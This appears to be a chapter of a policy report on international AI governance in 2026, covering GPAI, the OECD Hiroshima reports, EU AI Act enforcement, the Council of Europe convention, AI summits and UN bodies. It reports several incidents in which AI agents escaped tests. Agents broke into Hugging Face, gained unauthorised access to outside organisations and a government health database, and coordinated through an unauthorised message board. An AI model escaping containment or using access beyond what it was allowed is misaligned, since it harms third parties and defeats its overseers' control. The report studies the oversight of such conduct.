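In December 2018 France and Canada announced plans for an international panel of AI experts, which became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The OECD (2024) later described the partnership's goal as bringing policymakers and leading experts together to narrow the gap between theory and practice. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) dates the partnership's founding to 15 June 2020, with fourteen countries and the European Union as members. The United States joined at the start under President Trump, whose officials now reject global governance of AI. Three small countries, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia, were also founding members.

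GPAI's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them, and one in Tokyo joined later. Canada, France and Japan each pay for their own centre. GPAI had no power to demand anything from a company, and none of the four groups dealt specifically with how companies develop frontier models.

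By 2023 GPAI's finances and structure were in trouble. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement that ran out in December. The members failed to negotiate a new one, so they extended the old one by six months while a working group, initially of 18 members, looked for a solution. The plan they agreed on (GPAI 2024) describes the main defects. GPAI and the OECD had separate but overlapping secretariats and separate networks of AI experts, and a GPAI member's contribution was €54,000. Members also asked for a body whose operations served them, which suggests that some governments thought the experts had been following their own interests.

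The merger gave governments more control over what GPAI publishes. A report can carry the GPAI name only if all the members approve it. Experts may still work on subjects outside the agreed programme, but only under a separate brand and without money from the common budget. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. This control should make the output more relevant to governments, but it also makes GPAI less likely to publish anything awkward for one of them.

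It is hard to find much that GPAI's research has changed. GPAI's summary of the February 2026 ministerial meeting praised it for building "important bridges" between research and policy, but named no law or company practice that had changed as a result (GPAI, 2026).

### What a small member can do in GPAI

The merged partnership began in July 2024 with 44 countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing membership to 46 countries plus the European Union. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that they apply the human rights condition loosely.

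The eight members outside the OECD each pay €20,000 a year, or €160,000 in all. The secretariat's money comes mainly from the OECD's own budget. The fee is a minor obstacle for a small country, which will have more trouble finding people to send.

| Body | Who belongs | What it does | What a small member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Sets the general direction, usually once a year | Chair it, though the chair normally pays for the meeting |
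| Plenary | Officials from all members | Approves reports, the work programme and new members by consensus, at least twice a year | Hold out for changes to any text, or block it |
| Steering Group | Interested members, with business, unions, civil society and experts | Prepares proposals, as often as monthly, but decides nothing | Propose projects and agenda items |

Small members have used these openings. The merger plan gave Slovakia and Serbia early turns as co-chairs, and Singapore's minister for digital development co-chaired the February 2026 council with South Korea's science minister. The Steering Group probably offers a small country the most influence, because proposals take shape there before the whole membership sees them. But a ministry with one AI specialist may not be able to spare that person every month. A country can also gain influence if one of its experts chairs a working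 group, because those chairs sit in both the Steering Group and the Plenary.

The consensus rule gives Malta and the United States the same veto, so a report that criticised American developers could not appear under GPAI's name if the US government objected. On money, however, members outside the OECD have less say than OECD members, because GPAI's budget ultimately forms part of the OECD budget, which OECD members adopt.

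### The Hiroshima reports as evidence

In 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It later asked the OECD to monitor who follows the code. The OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven groups. They ask how an organisation

- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages risks and protects its information
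- reports publicly on its AI systems
- governs itself and handles incidents
- labels content made with AI
- invests in safety research
- promotes wider human interests.

A simpler second version followed in May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written ones and adds questions on AI agents.

The scheme resembles an observational study in which the subjects decide whether to take part and then describe themselves. The register kept by the OECD gives the following numbers of reports:

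| Country | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Japan, which chaired the G7 when it agreed the code, had the most reports in the first round. France went from no reports to ten in the year it chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the second version. A government that campaigns for reports can evidently get them, at least from domestic companies.

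Few of the reports come from frontier developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken part, but Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have not. Amazon reported in 2025 but not yet in 2026. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. The organisations that did report include the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. Such broad participation may help spread good habits among users of AI, but an average over all the reports is weak evidence about frontier development.

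#### What the reports contain

In its analysis of the first round, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, most were either adding AI to their existing risk management or setting up a separate system for it, and some used outside auditors. The organisations were much less consistent about disclosing what data they trained on.

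In the second round, 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026, of which 26 build or use AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. Whole-system assessments matter because an agent does harm through what it can reach, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. One of the eight was a firm with fewer than ten employees, so being small does not excuse the other 18, though some of them may do more than they reported.

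The most thorough independent study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It is based on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people in the field and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models, which makes the reports hard to compare. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores that would show whether the tests worked.

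Some developers of the underlying models were vague about how their policies work in practice and relied on documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues noted that, paradoxically, the companies under the most public scrutiny and with the most staff to answer questions may give less detail than others. This is partly because many of the questions covered whether an organisation does something, but not how. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the scheme submitted a report.

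#### Who checks the answers

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that open, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if its report turns out to be false, if it acts against what it reported, or if it fails to report for more than a year. But the OECD carries out no inspections, so it would have to learn of a false answer from a journalist, a rival or an employee.

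Without outside checks or a comparison group, the reports cannot show that the scheme has made anyone safer. Companies that already manage risk well have the least to lose by reporting, so their good practices may be the reason they took part, not a result of the scheme. Repeated reports could reveal changes over time, and about 16 organisations have reported twice. But the OECD rewrote the questions between rounds, so some changes in the answers will come from the new form.

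The reports do let customers, regulators and courts compare what a developer told the OECD with what it later did, and hold it to those statements. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider the reports when buying or funding AI. A small country could do this in its own public procurement without anyone's permission. Bogen and colleagues also recommend that companies make the reports easier to trust by disclosing which parts an independent auditor has examined and what the auditor found.

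### Defining and counting incidents

Governments can compare incidents only if they count the same things. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. In February 2025 it published a proposed common format for incident reports. It also runs a public monitor that collects news reports of incidents and hazards.

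The distinction between incidents and hazards suits frontier development. If a model gets out of a test environment and is stopped before it does damage, that is a hazard, and investigators can learn from it as aviation authorities learn from near misses. But a monitor built on news reports can include only what is already public, so it could not have included the containment problems at Anthropic and OpenAI until Mills reported them.

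*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, argues that even legal duties to report do not reliably bring incidents to light or lead to independent investigations. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. A common definition might have helped in California if it was broad and the state had used it as its threshold, but it would not have given anyone the power to investigate.

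### Scores on the four tasks

| Task | OECD | GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Good on definitions and broad principles, with no limits for frontier development | Weak, since it mainly promotes the OECD's principles |
| Obtaining information | Fair, with public reports from three frontier developers, all voluntary | Weak on developers, though its experts can advise governments |
| Verifying it | Very weak, because staff check only that a report is complete | None |
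| Compelling compliance | Very weak, with peer pressure on governments and removal from a list for companies | None |

The OECD scores low on verification and compliance because governments gave it no inspectors and no right to demand documents. It could still improve verification without a new treaty. One of the government testing institutes could choose a few statements from each frontier developer's report and ask the company for evidence. If the company refused, the OECD could publish the refusal beside the company's report.

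### Does soft law lead to binding law?

Supporters of soft law see it as preparation for binding law. Governments first agree on wording, officials and companies get used to it, and legislators can then write laws that are compatible across borders. The best evidence for this is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which began in a non-binding text and was adopted in EU law and a Council of Europe treaty. The Hiroshima reports may follow the same path. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* examines how they overlap with the EU's requirements, and companies that have to answer both will want the questions to match. In the OECD's review, several governments described the principles as a basis that legislation needed to complete.

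The opposing argument is that soft law lets governments and companies appear to act. The United States has supported the OECD principles since 2019, yet the scheme it set up in June 2026 for early access to frontier models is voluntary. Similarly, a company can point to its Hiroshima report when a legislator proposes an audit. Bogen and colleagues warned that if outsiders cannot tell how companies carry out their policies, observers and the companies themselves may come to see the reports as public relations.

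The evidence supports a limited version of the first view. The EU wanted an AI law for its own reasons and would have found a definition of AI elsewhere, so the OECD influenced the law's wording more than the decision to legislate. There is also no clear case of a government abandoning a planned law because the OECD's principles made it unnecessary. Soft law seems to help governments that already intend to regulate and to place little burden on others.

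The OECD could go further by adopting a Decision on a narrow subject, such as reporting serious AI incidents to other members. A Decision binds all members except those that abstain. The United States would have to abstain rather than object, since the council normally acts by agreement of all its members. The Decision would then not bind the country where most frontier developers are based, but it could cover incidents that affect people or companies in the countries that accepted it.

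### What China's absence costs

China's absence leaves the largest gap in the information the OECD collects. Only organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or GPAI, or adhere to the Recommendation, may submit a Hiroshima report. As Bogen and colleagues describe it, this rule appears to exclude DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI even if they wanted to take part. People in GPAI countries can download Chinese open-weight models, but their governments have no Hiroshima reports on how the developers tested them.

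The gap also weakens the case for disclosure in the United States. An American company that reveals more about its safety practices gets no matching information from its Chinese competitors, and it can use that as an excuse to share less. Even if OECD members agreed on how to define a hazard, inspectors would have no shared definition to use with Beijing. The G20 principles offer a little common ground, but they date from 2019 and omit the OECD's later wording on overriding or shutting down dangerous systems.

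Admitting China to GPAI would also have drawbacks. Every current member would have to agree, and China could then veto reports, work programmes and further members. Members would probably find it harder to agree on anything that touched on human rights or state control of AI. A smaller step would be to accept Hiroshima reports from companies in any country, without giving their governments a seat. The OECD would learn only what Chinese companies chose to disclose, as is already the case with American companies.

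## The European Union's binding rules for frontier developers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information from a developer on behalf of 27 countries and fine a company that refuses, whereas the OECD can only ask for it. This is the clearest existing case of states jointly holding legal power over foreign frontier developers. The power comes from the AI Act, a law in force since August 2024 that covers uses of AI from hiring software to medical devices. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

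### How the law applies to a company in California

The chapter applies to a Californian company when it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, free or for a fee, as a download or over the internet. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). The company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it has no base in the EU, it must usually also appoint a representative there.

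Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 39,000-chip site in the earlier example would pass in about a week. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. It may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific advisers.

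The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents and its response to them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

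### The Code of Practice

These duties are broad, so a company may not know how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detailed guidance until European technical standards are ready. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

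Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance which risks it would accept and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. The developer normally has outside evaluators test the model too. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report may be incomplete because the company only has to report what it knows at the time, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

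According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which apparently cannot submit Hiroshima reports, have legal duties in the EU once they offer their models there. Enforcing those duties would be harder, because a Chinese company with few assets in Europe has little for the Commission to seize, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

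### The AI Office's powers

The office has three powers, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity. First, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the scientific advisers raise an alert, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and this may include access to the source code. Finally, it can require the company to reduce a risk or, as a last resort, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

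These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3 per cent ceiling to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gave a ceiling of 1 per cent for them.

The Commission imposes these fines directly. Under the EU's privacy law, by contrast, each country has its own regulator, and Christoph blamed underfunded and inconsistent authorities for slow enforcement.

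### Enforcement up to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose AI models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the Act take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on examining models and imposing fines take effect |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
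| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The July amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not enforcement against frontier developers. The August rules, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), specify how a company must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses experts, and how a company facing a fine can see the case file and reply.

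Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described supervision before August as very cooperative. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the AI Office's requests for information of 24 August went to dozens of companies. They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that one security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

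During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Euronews report at length. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

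By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no finding that a frontier developer had broken the Act. That is not unusually slow, since it also fined nobody in the first year of enforcing its law on large online platforms, which began in 2023, though it opened cases within months. So far, however, it has publicly used only its power to demand information, so it has to rely on companies' own accounts. The EU now has a legal right to verify those accounts, which no other coalition has, but it has not yet shown that it can.

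Companies are also the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received no formal incident report. Soares (2026) wrote in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission's scientific advisers warned in October that many incidents may go unreported. Employees and business partners can now report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel, which may reveal some of these incidents.

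The office is small for this work. About 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Christoph cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers were adequate but the office lacked political backing, money and expertise.

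### Development, testing and internal use

The Commission told Soares that the duties for a model sold in the EU cover its "entire lifecycle", from the start of the main pretraining run until the company retires it. On this reading, a developer that trains a model in Texas must secure the weights there if it wants to sell the model in Paris. Article 55 supports this reading, because the risks that companies must assess under it include those arising from development. But under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. Lawyers disagree about how to reconcile the two articles, and no court has decided.

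The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case because it happened during a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison fits the facts, since Hugging Face has customers in the EU, but the wording of a law about products may not support it. The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well.

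*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after a model had escaped. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can announce that it has fixed the fault or shut the model down, but that the more important question is how to prevent the next incident. He suggested that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until the company had solved its safety problems.

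The Act is even harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own staff. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally. On this reading, only the research and testing before that point would be exempt, along with systems built purely for scientific research. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, which could include an American developer's internal system if staff in its Dublin office used the results.

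This argument has a weakness, because the rule about output refers to AI systems, whereas the Article 55 duties belong to companies that place a model on the market. The Act's preamble offers a possible way to bring the internal model under those duties. It says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a developer's internal model writes most of the code behind the products it sells, a regulator could argue that its use is essential. The developer would answer that the internal model is a tool, like its other software, and that the law regulates the finished product.

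Until a court settles the question, a company that keeps its strongest model out of Europe has a good case that it doesn't have to tell the AI Office anything about it. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### How a small member state takes part

EU countries share in this power first by helping to make the laws. Most EU laws need the votes of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Malta counts as much as Germany towards the 15 but adds only about 0.1 per cent of the population. Small countries also take turns chairing the Council, where the governments negotiate. Cyprus, with about a million people, chaired it in the first half of 2026, when the governments and Parliament were negotiating the amendments to the AI Act.

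Each member state has one seat on the AI Board, whatever its size. The board advises the Commission and helps national regulators apply the AI Act consistently. It cannot order the AI Office to investigate a developer, so a minister who wants an investigation has to persuade the Commission.

A small country with one outstanding specialist may gain more from that person's work on the EU's Scientific Panel than from its vote in the Council. The panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission chooses for renewable 24-month terms and who do not represent their governments. They advise on which models pose a systemic risk and can formally alert the AI Office to one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel's members nominated an Irish researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. In October they held a special meeting on loss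 of control, on whether people can still monitor models, and on AI that improves itself, as the European Commission announced.

National regulators have no direct power over frontier models. They deal with most other AI systems, and the European Union's rules for the panel let them ask it for help. Many countries are behind even in this role. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites European Parliament research service figures showing that only eight countries had named a contact point by March 2026, though the Act required one by August 2025. Because the AI Office supervises frontier models centrally, a country with a weak regulator gets the same protection from them as its neighbours, but it cannot act against a frontier developer under the Act on its own.

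Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but belong to its single market through the European Economic Area. They generally adopt the market's rules without a vote in the Council or any other say in the final decision, though their officials and experts can influence drafts.

### Whether companies comply, delay or stay away

The EU's rules should have effects outside Europe, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. Testing the model for dangerous abilities covers every market, since the weights are the same everywhere. Guarding those weights well in one country also gains the developer nothing if it guards them badly in another. It can more easily limit copyright summaries and user notices to a single market.

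The evidence that companies have changed their behaviour is weaker than this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it aligns its safety, security and transparency work with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI had its own safety procedures before the Code existed, and its description cannot show what it would have done without the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems. The duties had applied for almost a year by then, though the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

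There is also some evidence that companies withhold or delay products in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based there. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than elsewhere in 2023. Both cases had more to do with privacy law than with the AI Act, so they reveal little about the effect of the rules for frontier models.

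Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so European institutions waited months for access, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). IAPP reported that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to one of its new models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency because of the short notice. Anthropic later offered the agency access. A Commission spokesman said that once the enforcement powers began, the EU would make sure it got access if it needed it. Whether the EU could insist on access to a model that a company had never offered there would again depend on what counts as placing it on the market.

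### Pressure from the US government

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the new powers could add to an already tense relationship with American companies. The US government had objected to European technology rules before August 2026. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December, weeks after the Commission fined X under its law on online platforms, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. Neither action concerned the AI Act, but officials preparing to fine an American AI developer will be aware of both.

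So far the Commission has gone ahead with enforcement, starting on the planned date and sending American companies requests for information within three weeks. These requests are a mild step, however, and Washington would have more reason to retaliate over a large fine or a ban.

The two governments could also give a company contradictory orders. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so again while the AI Office was demanding access to one of those models, Anthropic would have to disobey one of the two governments. The EU's strongest penalty, removing the model from its market, would have no effect, because the American order would already have removed it.

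### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. It has 46 member countries and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it. Early signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States, Norway, Iceland and San Marino.

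The convention binds governments, not developers. Governments must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, that people harmed by one have a remedy, and that someone assesses and reduces the risks. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, each government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks another way. The convention does not set a compute threshold or create inspectors.

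The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. This exemption is narrower than the one in the AI Act because it excludes testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That wording could give a government some support for regulating dangerous tests, although an agent that breaks into a company's servers does not always violate anyone's human rights.

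A country that signs the convention becomes a party only once it ratifies. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and a year after it opened for signature it had not reached that number. Parties will report to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss their record but cannot fine them. Ratifying requires little of a small country outside the EU and gives it a seat at that conference, but no way to demand anything from a company in California.

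## What governments and companies have signed

Outside the European Union, governments have mostly dealt with frontier AI by signing declarations, some of which companies have also signed. These declarations are not legally binding, but they are good evidence of what states will accept, because a government that dislikes the wording can refuse to sign, and several have.

### The four AI summits

Britain began a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. The table shows the main text from each summit.

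| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Countries that Britain had not invited | Study the risks of frontier AI together and make policies at home | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | Publish a safety policy, and stop if a risk becomes intolerable | Mostly the companies themselves |
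| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Nobody |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI country | Spread the benefits of AI more widely | Nobody |

At Bletchley, the United States and China accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, also agreed that governments should help test models before release. The next summit text that both countries signed, in New Delhi, was mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits.

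The two countries that refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain, had nearly opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

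Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined texts that governments had agreed in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies up to mid-2025. He found that the texts constantly pair the opportunities of AI with its risks. This helps governments with different priorities sign the same text, since each can cite the part it prefers. He also found that states keep the final say over what is agreed, even when companies take part in the discussions.

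### Whether companies kept their promises

The promise companies made in Seoul was stronger than anything governments had signed at the summits. Each company agreed to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below it, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own limit, and no outsider could overrule it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work on common limits before the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, and the Paris declaration contained no such limits.

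Twelve of the 20 companies went on to publish safety policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all the policies lacked the details that the Seoul promise most needed: a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept and the abilities that would make it pause development.

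In 2023 and 2024, companies made an earlier set of commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, reporting and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to assess 16 companies against the eight commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

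A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so this study measures disclosure more than conduct. A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year after the company ranked first. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

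No institution has the authority to settle disputes over the promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it did not publish a safety report until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess AI and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss the panel's findings. The panel has members from all five UN regions and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its first report covers seven fields, from security to child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while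 reliable methods of control lagged behind.

The panel can also publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. One published as the General Assembly opened in September 2026 described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. It gave diplomats from countries without AI specialists an account that came from neither OpenAI nor the US government. But the panel cannot inspect a developer or demand documents, so it depends on what others disclose.

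The UN invited all its members to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and 170 countries took part (Finlay, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026). More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judged that it could not impose binding limits on the United States or China but could make other countries' rules more compatible. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a minimum by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports usable across borders.

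Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Geneva discussions on safety with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In September they proposed that independent testers check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. They also wanted a formal channel between the panel and the diplomats, who were working separately from it, and a trust fund so that poorer countries could attend. There is little time to build this into the process, because although the panel has a three-year remit, the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting of the Dialogue, in May 2027.

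### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding measures on all members. Britain called its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that on the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed another incident, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

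The four guest speakers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese companies were also expected, but the Chinese state news agency named neither among the speakers afterwards.

The guests' proposals overlapped a good deal. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, and Altman asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, with fast incident reports. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as systems that let states evaluate frontier models. These ideas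 cover standards, information and verification. For compliance, Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reported that Bengio called for licences for frontier AI. Licences are the hardest of these proposals for Washington to accept because they would let a government stop a developer in advance.

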